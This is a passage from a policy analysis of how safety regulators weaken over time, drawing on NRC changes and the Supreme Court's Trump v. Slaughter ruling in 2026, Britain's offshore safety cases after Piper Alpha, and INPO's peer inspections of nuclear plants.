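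Some of this work began before the order. Congress had asked for a new licensing route for advanced reactors in a law that took effect in 2019, and the NRC finished the route in March 2026, almost two years before the legal deadline. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, told Camacho that the NRC was already getting faster and that the administration had wrongly assumed it was the problem. White House review has also delayed some rules. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule for fusion machines in May 2025, but the White House began its review in July and was still reviewing the draft the following February.

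By 20 May 2026, a year into the order, the NRC had completed five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more. Most of the rest came out that summer. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* counted eight proposals with comment periods in July and August. The largest proposal, released on 1 July, has 553 pages of changes to reactor licensing, siting and oversight (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The staff had less than five months to collect comments on it, answer them and write a final version before the deadline.

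The table shows some of the rules the NRC issued in final form in 2026.

| Rule | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reactor licensing | 30 March | New route for designs that differ from today's water-cooled reactors |
| Expiry dates | By 20 May | Some older rules will lapse under set conditions, including one on studying the effects of an aircraft crash |
| Reactors tested by other departments | Announced 22 October | Companies can reuse data from Energy Department and Pentagon projects |
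| Contested licence hearings | 3 November | Strict deadlines and three tracks according to complexity |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | 17 November | Fewer compulsory reviews |

The October rule has attracted the most concern about independence. The Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy bodies were among its critics. Opponents argued that it could bypass independent civilian oversight and that military data might be classified. The NRC answered that it would still review every design itself and added a passage stating that the rule did not lower any safety standard. A company that has run a test reactor for the Energy Department has useful data, and it makes sense for the NRC to read it. Steve Burns, a former NRC chair, told Camacho that the real test will be what the NRC decides about designs the other departments have already approved.

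The NRC also changed its plans for the hearings rule after public comment. It dropped a proposal to limit which non-lawyers could represent the public, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The formal procedure for making rules evidently still affects the outcome to some extent, although White House review has moved much of the earlier discussion out of public view.

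The advisory committee warned about Fermi 1 in 1956. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and no longer review licence renewals routinely. There is a reasonable case for this, since its reviews of familiar designs took a long time and, in the view of many people the Nuclear Innovation Alliance interviewed, added little. But the committee would also lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its right to propose a rule and get an answer within 90 days. Those powers let experts raise problems nobody had asked them about. The NRC estimates the change would save less than $400,000 a year. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December.

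The NRC's guidance for reactors that other departments have approved took effect on 23 November, the last day of the 18 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

### The Supreme Court on removal protection

Hanson had a good legal argument in June 2025. By statute, a president could dismiss an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to protect members of such commissions. The court overruled that precedent in 2026.

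The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He cited none of the causes that the statute required. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that officials who exercise it act on his behalf and must answer to him. Roberts concluded that Congress cannot restrict the president's reasons for removing these officials, because they can answer to him only if he can remove them.

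The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The court treats an agency as exercising executive power if it writes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them for the government. The NRC writes binding rules and fines plant owners. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *The End of the Independent Agency*, lists it among the commissions that Congress modelled on the FTC. In a separate case on the same day, the court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history.

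Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had upset more than a century of law and practice, and had not explained why only the central bank should be exempt. Roberts answered a different argument, that Congress had relied on the old precedent to create independent agencies. He wrote that freedom from the president often makes an agency more subservient to Congress. The NRC's history gives that claim some support, because one senator's budget threat in 1998 helped to change how the agency inspected every reactor in the country, even though its commissioners had legal protection.

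The protection still had some value, because a commissioner who voted to shut down a reactor could lose an argument with Congress and keep the job. Now a president who wants the reactor to run can replace that commissioner.

Congress can still make an agency harder for a president to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or more than a simple majority for its decisions. The Senate can also refuse to confirm a president's nominees. These measures can only stop a commission from acting. That would help if the commission were about to vote to weaken a rule, but would do harm if it needed to order a damaged plant to shut down.

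The court also left open how far down an agency the president's removal power extends. The Congressional Research Service thinks the court's reasoning could affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants. Resident inspectors are civil servants, and they would have less reason to report unwelcome findings if they could be fired for doing so.

### Is political direction capture?

Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists describes the changes at the NRC as an experiment to test the "tech bros' theory" that overregulation has held back nuclear power. Technology companies need electricity for artificial intelligence, and prominent investors allied with Trump had criticized the agency and called for faster permits. Reactor start-ups gained from the changes, and two, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, supported the October rule in public comments. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC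 under President Obama, says politicians and the industry are now influencing the regulator.

This is better evidence of industry action than exists for the offshore merger, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Trump made his aims public, and Congress had moved in the same direction with votes from both parties. Companies that lobbied for what he already wanted may have had little effect on him. The changes have also not consistently favoured the industry, since staff cuts and White House review can both delay the licences that companies are waiting for. Longstreth and colleagues, who also want more reactors built, fear that too much restructuring will slow the NRC down and cause nuclear power to lose the public's trust.

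So "political direction" describes the events of 2025 and 2026 better than "capture" does. The distinction may not matter much to someone who lives near a reactor, since a weakened rule protects them no better if a president weakened it openly than if a company did so quietly. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because limits on gifts and industry jobs would not have kept Hanson on the commission, and after the Supreme Court's ruling a stronger removal clause probably wouldn't protect commissioners either.

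White House review will also make capture harder to detect. To learn whether companies changed a rule, an investigator needs to compare the staff's draft with the final text and find out who asked for the edits. Burns says the new procedure has made the NRC's work less transparent.

A later president could use the same powers to make the NRC stricter, by replacing the chairman, removing the Energy Department's adviser and ordering another revision of the rules. Rebuilding the senior staff would take much longer, because new inspectors and engineers need years to learn to recognise warning signs like those the NRC missed at Davis-Besse.

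## Two comparison cases: British offshore safety and INPO

Two safety arrangements that followed disasters have lasted more than thirty years, and they offer a check on conclusions drawn only from regulators that failed. Britain moved offshore safety to a different regulator after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's reactors. Britain has not had another platform fire on the scale of Piper Alpha, and no American reactor core has melted since Three Mile Island.

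### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On the night of 6 July 1988 a pump on Piper Alpha tripped, and workers tried to start a second one. They did not know that its safety valve was missing, because nobody had told them at the shift handover and the platform's system of work permits had broken down. The leak that followed caused an explosion and a series of fires, which killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a 13-month public inquiry. According to Vielvoye (1990), an editor at the Oil & Gas Journal, Cullen found that the operator, Occidental Petroleum, had taken a superficial attitude to the risk of a major accident. For example, scale would have blocked many nozzles of the platform's water deluge system even if the pumps had worked.

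The Department of Energy had inspected the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the fire. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Cullen considered its inspections "of little use as a test of safety". He blamed this partly on a persistent shortage of staff and poor guidance, but he doubted that this type of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety. If he was right, hiring more inspectors would not have been enough.

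In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1990), Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. The two men were probably counting different jobs. Wakeham admitted that the department had trouble recruiting, and said it had raised inspectors' pay by 23 percent.

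Cullen recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land. The government accepted this and his 105 other recommendations. The move resembles Salazar's break-up of MMS, but the official reason was different. Wakeham told Parliament that Cullen had not based his recommendation on independence and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. Wakeham ran the department, so he had an interest in saying this.

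In 1980 most members of an official committee on how to organise offshore safety preferred to leave the work with the Department of Energy. Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity* reports that by the time of the inquiry even the oil companies' trade association was asking Cullen for one authority to replace the four bodies that shared the work.

### What a safety case requires

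Cullen thought many of the old regulations imposed particular solutions and had fallen behind the technology. Under the system he proposed, each company has to argue in writing that its own installation is safe. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), this document, called a safety case, must show that the company has adequate systems for managing health and safety and has reduced the risk from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. HSE assesses the safety case and decides whether to accept it. Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation without an accepted safety case.

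A conventional rule for the refuge where a crew shelters from a fire might require walls that resist flames for an hour. In a safety case, the company would have to identify the fires that could happen on that platform, estimate how long they might burn, and show that people could survive in the refuge until they could leave. The company cannot defend itself by pointing to an outdated rule, and the regulator does not have to write a new rule for every new design. But HSE's staff need more expertise to judge the company's argument than to check whether a wall meets a fixed standard.

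According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, companies submitted 215 safety cases for existing installations and designs, and only one was late, by a day. HSE estimated that compliance would cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of its forecast. HSE also reported evidence that risk had fallen substantially, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds because it came from risk estimates in a limited number of the companies' own safety cases.

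Researchers from Aberdeen University also interviewed managers at 21 companies for HSE's evaluation. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten others mainly credited Cullen's report. Some managers thought the shock of the disaster had mattered most, so it is hard to say how much of the early improvement came from the new law.

Death rates are a better comparison. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon spill, compared offshore deaths in American and European waters from 2004 to 2009. The American rate per hour worked was more than four times as high, though many of the same companies operated in both places. Regulation probably explains part of the difference, but the European figures cover several national systems, so they don't show the effect of the British system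 alone.

Some critics opposed bringing the safety case to the United States. *Lessons from the North Sea* objects that companies' plans are confidential and that the British system tolerates too much risk, up to one death per 1,000 workers. It also argues that the United States had too few inspectors in the Gulf to assess so many detailed arguments.

### What HSE found on ageing platforms

In 2004 HSE, worried about ageing installations, began a three-year inspection campaign called Key Programme 3 (KP3). Equipment failures had killed two workers in 2002. Powell (2008), then head of HSE's offshore division, described the results in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*. Inspectors visited nearly 100 installations run by 33 companies and checked the equipment meant to prevent a major accident or limit its effects. They marked each element green if they found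 no deterioration, amber if the deterioration called for a letter to the company, and red if they were considering enforcement action.

More than half of the sites had plant in poor physical condition, according to Safety and Health Practitioner's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). Offshore Technology puts the figure at nearly 60 percent. Discussing mobile drilling rigs, Powell singled out refuge doors, refuge ventilation and deluge systems, all of which had been problems on Piper Alpha. He thought the rigs maintained their safety equipment about as well as the fixed platforms did.

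Powell traced the decline to the 1990s, when oil prices were low and companies cut their offshore workforce and then their maintenance. *Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"* (Whyte, Tombs and Smith, 1995) discusses an industry initiative of that period called "Cost Reductions in a New Era". In the same years, HSE was accepting the first safety cases, in which companies argued that they had their risks under control, so companies were letting equipment deteriorate while they held accepted safety cases. Powell added that many companies claimed in their safety cases to manage safety better than average, but few had formal arrangements for improving it.

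KP3 is clear evidence of decay on the platforms, but it is harder to say whether the regulator had decayed too. The problem had existed for years before HSE examined it across the industry. Powell blamed the companies' senior managers, though he headed the inspectorate and was unlikely to blame it. Still, HSE found the problem without waiting for another disaster, and it published results that embarrassed the industry. MMS, in contrast, commissioned research on weak blowout preventers and then let companies vouch for their own equipment.

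In July 2008 Parliament held a debate to mark twenty years since Piper Alpha. HSE's *Key programme final reports* records that the minister responsible for HSE used the occasion to order a review of the industry's progress. The review found that companies had improved the condition of their plant, but Energy Voice reports that inspectors were still finding faults in refuges. HSE ran another inspection programme on ageing installations from 2011 to 2013, according to its *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations*.

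### The record on leaks

The Piper Alpha fire began with a leak, so counts of oil and gas leaks give some warning of a major accident. Cullen wanted the regulator to keep a database of leaks, and HSE's published records begin in October 1992. The table combines figures from Wired-Gov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* (2003), BBC News' *Offshore oil and gas leaks up by almost a quarter*, and two sets of statistics from the website of the trade association Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), *Quarterly HCR Stats Q4 2023* (2024) and *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026).

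| Period | All releases | Significant | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001/02 | 241 | – | – |
| 2018 | 101 | – | 6 |
| 2019 | 125 | – | 3 |
| 2022 | 75 | 20 | 2 |
| 2023 | 85 | 20 | 0 |
| 2024 | 92 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 67 | 19 | 0 |

Total releases have fallen a long way since 2001, but not steadily. Oil & Gas IQ's *Asset integrity management in today's UK industry* reports no improvement from 2006 to 2008, then a 17.5 percent drop in major and significant releases in 2008/09. In 2018 HSE warned companies that some releases had come "perilously close to disaster", and the total rose by almost a quarter the next year.

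The early and late totals are not strictly comparable because HSE changed how it classified releases in 2014 and 2015. Britain also produces much less oil and gas than it did in 2001, which would reduce leaks even if maintenance had not improved. Three years without a major release is encouraging, but there are so few in any year that chance could account for much of it.

Leak counts also can't show whether HSE has kept enough experienced inspectors. HSE still publishes yearly figures on offshore accidents and enforcement, most recently in its *Annual offshore statistics and regulatory activity report 2024* (2026).

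### Why the British arrangement lasted

According to OEUK's *Quarterly HCR 2026 Q1* (2026), HSE still regulates offshore safety, while the energy department's inspectors handle pollution. Britain has kept safety separate for about twice as long as the United States, which reunited its offshore regulator after sixteen years.

The structure probably helped. HSE does not lease the seabed, and it regulates many industries, so oil companies are only one of the groups that want something from it. But the separation did not end political pressure. Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, cites a confidential note of a meeting between the oil companies' association and Tim Eggar, a former energy minister. According to the note, Eggar urged the companies to leave "no stone unturned" in finding rules to remove. Woolfson, a critic of the oil companies,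 says the industry effectively vetoed successive sets of regulations. That seems too strong, because managers in the 1995 survey complained about how many new regulations they had to follow, including one on fires and explosions.

The companies also had little reason to oppose the safety case. They had spent more than £1 billion on it, and their managers generally supported it. The safety case set goals and left companies to decide how to meet them, so a company short of money could cut maintenance without first getting a rule changed. This may explain why the law survived while the equipment deteriorated.

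The lack of another disaster does not explain much by itself. Drilling in American waters caused no large spill for four decades before 2010, and oversight fell behind. Britain had regular occasions to revisit offshore safety, such as the leak statistics and the anniversary debate. These renewed attention without a new accident, which would be rare under Downs's cycle.

### How INPO inspects its members

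The presidential commission on Three Mile Island called for the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Utilities founded INPO two months later, in December 1979. They fund it, and their chief executives make up most of its board. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the site and watched its operators handle simulated problems. INPO avoided checklists because it wanted inspectors to judge how people worked. It also matched industry salaries, which a government agency can rarely do.

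INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting, and other companies might offer to lend staff. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1. A grade of 5 would trigger a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

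The grades also affected each company's insurance premiums. Reactor owners insure their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charged the best-graded sites less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from another source, and none had ever tried.

### Hostages of each other

The best-known explanation for INPO's success comes from the political scientist Joseph Rees. In *Hostages of Each Other*, he argued that an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public against all nuclear plants, so every utility had a stake in how the others behaved. He based the book on more than a hundred interviews. Officials told him that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

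Companies that share a danger don't automatically cooperate, because each would prefer the others to pay for safety. INPO made it harder to leave safety to others, since a utility that neglected its plant would be embarrassed in front of its peers and pay higher premiums. The insurer was a mutual, so its losses from one member's accident also fell on the others. The small number of utilities probably helped too. Stigler argued that a few firms organise more easily than millions of citizens. His argument is usually used to explain lobbying against rules, but here it helps explain why 26 companies could organise to enforce them.

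INPO also had a government regulator, the NRC, behind it. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO followed up with letters, meetings and more inspections, but the company's response did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a plan to restart it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

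The National Commission treats Peach Bottom as the moment when INPO proved its power. The case is also evidence of how much INPO depended on the NRC, because years of peer pressure had not fixed the plant before the government closed it. The National Commission contrasts INPO with a voluntary programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which from 2004 left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

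### Secrecy and Davis-Besse

INPO shows its assessment of a plant only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers. It removes the plant's name before sharing lessons with the industry. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells the agency about serious problems at particular plants, but the public does not see the grades.

There is a good argument for this secrecy, since managers are likely to be more open with inspectors who will not publish what they find. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether INPO has become more lenient. No plant has received a grade 5 since the 1980s. This may be because the worst plants improved, and the number of automatic emergency shutdowns did fall considerably, but it could also be because inspectors became reluctant to fail their colleagues. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously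 enough, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse is strong evidence of a weakness in INPO's peer inspections. The hole had been growing for years, so an INPO team on a two-year schedule should have visited at least once during that period. Neither INPO nor the NRC stopped the corrosion in time. Inspectors from similar plants know what to look for, but they may also share the assumption that a familiar leak is harmless. Kwak's idea of cultural capture fits this danger, although the industry created INPO, so INPO was never an independent regulator to capture.

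### The oil industry's version

After Deepwater Horizon, the National Commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modelled on INPO. Like the utilities after Three Mile Island, they could afford one and had a reason to worry about their worst performer. The government would probably never match the companies' expertise, but it owned the oil and could make membership a condition of drilling.

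The commissioners also saw why the model might be hard to transfer to offshore drilling. Most nuclear plants stay in one place and use one of a few designs, while drilling rigs move and their technology keeps changing. Oil companies vary more in size than nuclear utilities and compete more directly. The companies also feared that inspectors from a rival would learn their technical secrets, and that cooperation might break competition law.

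The commission insisted that the new institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group. A company representative had told the commissioners that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could easily achieve.

In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in Houston, as part of API. The centre shares safety lessons among its members and accredits outside firms to audit members' safety management systems. This work is useful, and an independent auditor can find faults that a company has overlooked. But the centre lacks INPO's corps of inspectors and close link to a mutual insurer, and the commission had warned against placing such a body inside API.

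Oil companies were also less exposed to each other's accidents. The 2010 drilling suspension punished every company for BP's blowout, but it lasted only months. Federal law at the time capped a company's liability for most damages from an offshore spill at $75 million, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a safety rule. Congress considered raising the limit to as much as $10 billion, which would have made insurers watch drilling more closely. The proposal stalled when smaller producers said they could not afford the premiums.

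An earlier industry body had already weakened. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, oil companies promised to fund research on cleaning up oil, partly through a new non-profit, the Marine Spill Response Corporation. The National Commission found that the companies soon forgot those commitments "as memories dimmed", and neither they nor the government was ready when Macondo blew out.

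## What the cases share and where they differ

The time between a safety reform and the next failure or reversal ranged from three years in aviation to fifty in nuclear power. The dates are mostly firm, but a regulator can be weak for years before an accident reveals it, so the table gives the main doubt about each interval.

| Reform | Next failure or reversal | Years between | Main doubt about the interval | Main mechanism | Who drove it |
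|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore rules after the Santa Barbara spill, 1969 | Macondo blowout, 2010 | 41 | Inspection in the Gulf was already thin by 1985 | Drilling outgrew the regulator's staff and expertise | Congress, presidents, industry and agency |
| NRC replaces the AEC, 1975 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | 4 | Too short to tell decay from a weak start | AEC attitudes survived in the new agency | Agency |
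| NRC independence, 1975 | Executive order and dismissal of a commissioner, 2025 | 50 | Congress began to change the NRC's mission in 2024 | Open policy | President |
| Resident inspectors and INPO, from 1979 | Davis-Besse corrosion found, 2002 | At most 23 | The hole had been growing for years | Inspectors missed warnings and officials weighed the owner's costs | Agency, under pressure from industry and Congress |
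| British safety cases, 1992 | Inspectors find widespread poor maintenance, 2004–07 | 12–15 | Companies began cutting maintenance in the 1990s | Companies saved money on upkeep | Industry |
| US offshore agency split, 2010–11 | Merger, 2026 | 15–16 | Very little | Open policy | President and interior secretary |
| NRC orders after Fukushima, 2012 | Final rule leaves out updated hazards, 2019 | 7 | Very little | Commissioners dropped a requirement of uncertain cost | Agency |
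| FAA takes over final 737 MAX inspections, 2019 | Boeing regains them, 2026 | Nearly 7 | The return may not be decay | FAA judged Boeing ready without publishing criteria | Agency |
| Stricter law on delegation to Boeing, 2020 | Door plug blowout, 2024 | 3 | Factory inspection may have been weak before the law | Poorly targeted inspections | Agency and Boeing |

The number of years before an accident isn't enough to show that regulators weaken with age. Suppose a regulator stays equally strict and the chance of a serious accident is 5 percent each year. The average wait is 20 years, but there is a 19 percent chance of an accident within four years and a 13 percent chance of none for 40. A regulator that never changed could therefore have gone four years without an accident, as the NRC did, or 41, as the offshore regulators did. Staffing figures, inspection counts and abandoned rules are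 better evidence of decay.

Before Macondo and at Davis-Besse, the regulator relied on companies' assurances without checking them well enough. MMS accepted that blowout preventers would work, and the NRC accepted that the reactor could safely run for several more weeks. Capture can cause this, but so can a shortage of staff or expertise.

The reforms also differed in how much they changed. *Policy Shock*, a book edited by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, covers responses to crises ranging from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to reorganised institutions and tighter standards. When a cosmetic reform is undone, little strictness is lost. If Carrigan is right that the offshore split was largely symbolic, reversing it may have weakened oversight less than the sixteen-year interval suggests.

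### Does fading attention cause decay?

Downs's cycle implies that a regulator becomes stricter when the public is alarmed and relaxes as the alarm fades. The political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer tested part of this idea on the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects American mines. According to The New Republic's *Upper Big Branch Officials Are Facing Criminal Charges*, they found no significant change in MSHA's behaviour after a mining disaster that happened shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and got little publicity. They did find substantial changes after the highly publicised explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia, which killed 12 men in 2006.

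George W. Bush was president during both disasters, so a change of party cannot explain the difference. But two disasters are a small sample, and they may have differed in more than publicity.

Gordon and Hafer also compared the response to Sago under President Bush with the response under President Obama to the 2010 Upper Big Branch mine explosion, which killed 29 people. MSHA penalised more violations after both disasters, but it raised its average proposed penalty only under Obama. Mining companies then contested more of the violations. The researchers took this as a sign of political control from above, though they conceded that a disaster as deadly as Upper Big Branch might have produced the same response under Bush.

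Gordon and Hafer argue in *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture* (2013) that any account of a lenient regulator has to consider both the companies' efforts and the wishes of the officials' political superiors. The two influences can be hard to separate. Bush had appointed former mining executives to top posts at MSHA, so the political leadership may also have brought in the industry's views.

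There is less evidence that enforcement falls when attention does. Insurance Journal (2012) described a cycle in coal mining in which regulators and operators both take more care after a disaster and then grow complacent. But MSHA's staffing shows no sign of complacency in the four years between Sago and Upper Big Branch. The agency was short of inspectors at the time of Sago, then hired and trained hundreds, and was about to retrain them when Upper Big Branch exploded.

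In 1991, a fire at a chicken plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 workers behind doors locked to prevent theft. State safety inspectors had never visited the plant. Under threat of a federal takeover, the state doubled its inspectors to 115 by 1993. Claims Journal's *20 Years After North Carolina Plant Fire, Inspections Declining* (2011) reported that the state still had 114 inspectors eighteen years later, but the workforce had grown by 19 percent. Each inspector therefore had about 20 percent more workers to cover, even without a significant cut in staff.

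Regulators seem to weaken more often through neglected staffing than through outright repeal. Public alarm leads to a single increase in staff, and nobody later checks whether the new number is still enough. In North Carolina, inspections had fallen to their lowest level since 2001 and citations to their lowest in 17 years. The state's labour commissioner pointed to record low injury rates, so fewer citations could mean safer workplaces. But the state relied on companies to report their own injuries and rarely penalised those that did not.

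As an explanation, fading attention fits Congress best. After Upper Big Branch, Democrats proposed a bill with higher penalties, stronger whistleblower protection and subpoena power for mine regulators. Republicans blocked it, and The Nation's *Two Years After Upper Big Branch, Why Does Regulation Remain Weak?* reported that the bill's sponsors were still asking for action on the second anniversary. Congress also failed to write the split of the offshore regulator into law while Macondo was in the news. Both bills, though, had opponents even when attention was high.

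Budgets follow public attention less closely, and strictness can evidently outlast that attention for years once an agency has money and staff. According to a conference abstract, *Impact of Inspector Intensity On Enforcement and Deterrence*, the federal budget for fiscal 2012 doubled the offshore regulator's funding to $500 million and called for new inspectors. Newspaper coverage of offshore drilling had already returned to near its usual level by August 2010. The NRC was still issuing many more fines eight years after Three Mile Island than before the accident.

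Budgets and technology explain the weakening of MMS at least as much as the loss of public attention does. Constant public interest might have protected the agency from staff cuts, but its inspectors would still have needed training to understand deepwater equipment.

In 2025 and 2026, the president openly weakened the NRC's independence and merged the offshore bureaus. Critics noticed at once, and the Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026) quoted an environmental campaigner who said on the day of the announcement that the merger sounded like "yet another handout to the oil industry". Low public attention may have made the merger easier, but it does not explain why the president wanted it.

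The attention hypothesis therefore best explains when regulators become stricter. It also helps explain why later reversals meet little resistance. It explains decay much less well on its own, because decay usually requires someone who wants a change or an industry that outgrows its regulator.

### How the safeguards have performed

*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to Moss and Carpenter's book on capture, reviews research on how to prevent it. They think many existing protections work better than people assume, but they describe research on remedies as at an early stage.

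Structural separation has lasted longest where only Congress could undo it, as at the NRC. But the Energy Department's influence over the NRC since 2025 shows that a law protects an agency's structure better than its independence.

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that dividing oversight between regulators makes collusion harder, because each regulator holds only part of the information about a company and can do fewer favours on its own. In Moss and Carpenter's book, Nolan McCarty studied honest officials who fail because the industry is too complex for them. Moss and Carpenter point out that separation could make this problem worse by leaving each agency with fewer experts. MMS looks more like McCarty's case than Laffont and Martimort's. The officials who would have hired an oil company to contain the Macondo well would not have known more about containment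 if they had worked in a separate bureau.

Fixed terms and removal protection gave NRC commissioners some independence for decades, but did not protect the agency's budget from Congress. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, the president can probably remove members of most such commissions without cause.

Fees from industry can make a regulator less dependent on taxpayers, but they protect it only if politicians let it collect and spend the money. The NRC charges the companies it licenses, yet Congress still sets its budget, and Trump's 2025 order used limits on fees to enforce licensing deadlines. Industry funding lets INPO pay salaries high enough to attract experts. It is harder to tell whether that funding has made INPO lenient, because INPO keeps its grades secret.

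Legislators need to know what adequate oversight would cost, whoever pays for it. In Senate testimony summarised by the Center for Progressive Reform, Shapiro proposed that agencies publish ten-year estimates of the money they would need to carry out their legal duties. He also wanted Congress to study the effects of budget cuts when it reviewed an agency's performance. Either measure might have shown before 2010 that MMS had too few staff for its workload, though neither would have forced Congress to fund more.

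Limits on moving between agency and industry address a real but narrow problem. They could have stopped an MMS inspector from checking a company's platforms while he negotiated for a job there, but they would not have fixed MMS's lack of training, which was one reason it hired from the industry. McCarty recommends giving regulators of complex industries their own career paths and education. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison of federal agencies supports this, since it found that three public health agencies with their own scientific expertise were more independent of the companies they regulated than the firearms bureau was of gun dealers.

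The NRC rotates inspectors to try to limit the effects of familiarity. This might help, but there is little research on it. According to the *Inspector Intensity* abstract, earlier studies of social pressure on enforcers looked at individuals, even though inspectors often work in groups.

Inspectors general have been good at finding problems but much less able to get them fixed. The FAA accepted the Transportation Department auditors' call for measurable criteria but then published none, and the NRC rejected its inspector general's account of Davis-Besse. Requiring an agency to answer a report doesn't help much unless someone can also withhold a decision until the answer is adequate.

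Outside experts raised some of the earliest warnings. The AEC's advisory committee doubted the evidence for Fermi 1 before construction began, and the National Academies noted the shortage of surprise inspections offshore twenty years before Macondo. Neither could make the regulator act. Experts may also share the industry's outlook. Luigi Zingales, another contributor to the capture book, examines how special interests might influence academic economists, whom regulators treat as neutral. Kwak suggests appointing independent "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue against the prevailing view. That could help with cultural capture, but agencies may find it easy to ignore an official whose job is to disagree.

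Official consumer advocates have little direct record in these industries. In nuclear power, the Union of Concerned Scientists did similar work from outside government. Daniel Schwarcz's research suggests that consumer representatives do best when they share a clear purpose and combine expertise with public legitimacy. Gunnar Trumbull argues that scattered interests organise far more easily than capture theory predicts. His case studies usefully correct the theory, but they mostly concern consumer groups, and people who might suffer from a rare accident may not know they have a common interest until it happens.

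Public data has a better record, especially in Britain, where regular leak statistics gave journalists and inspectors a reason to revisit offshore safety without waiting for another disaster. Shapiro wanted Congress to require similar measures of how well each agency performs. However, a regulator that relies on companies' own reports may publish reassuring numbers that are wrong. People also have to see the data. Dyck, Moss and Zingales found that American lawmakers in the early twentieth century were more likely to change their usual votes on an issue after a press exposé.

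Ordinary rule-making procedure has also slowed decay, and probably helps explain why much of the 2016 well control rule survived two changes of president. But the courts that enforce this procedure usually act only after an agency has made a decision and someone with the right to sue has challenged it. They are far less useful when a regulator keeps its rules but inspects less.

Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz therefore want the White House office that reviews major rules to examine agencies' inaction as well. They think the office is hard for one industry to capture because it deals with many. Its review may protect a regulator from industry influence, but since 2025 the same kind of review has given the White House more control over the NRC.

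### The case against strong insulation

A regulator that is hard to overrule may also become slow, unaccountable or obstructive. Critics who want more reactors see the NRC this way. Needless delay costs companies and their customers money, and it may postpone the opening of safer new plants. If an insulated agency refuses to recognise these harms, voters have few ways to correct it.

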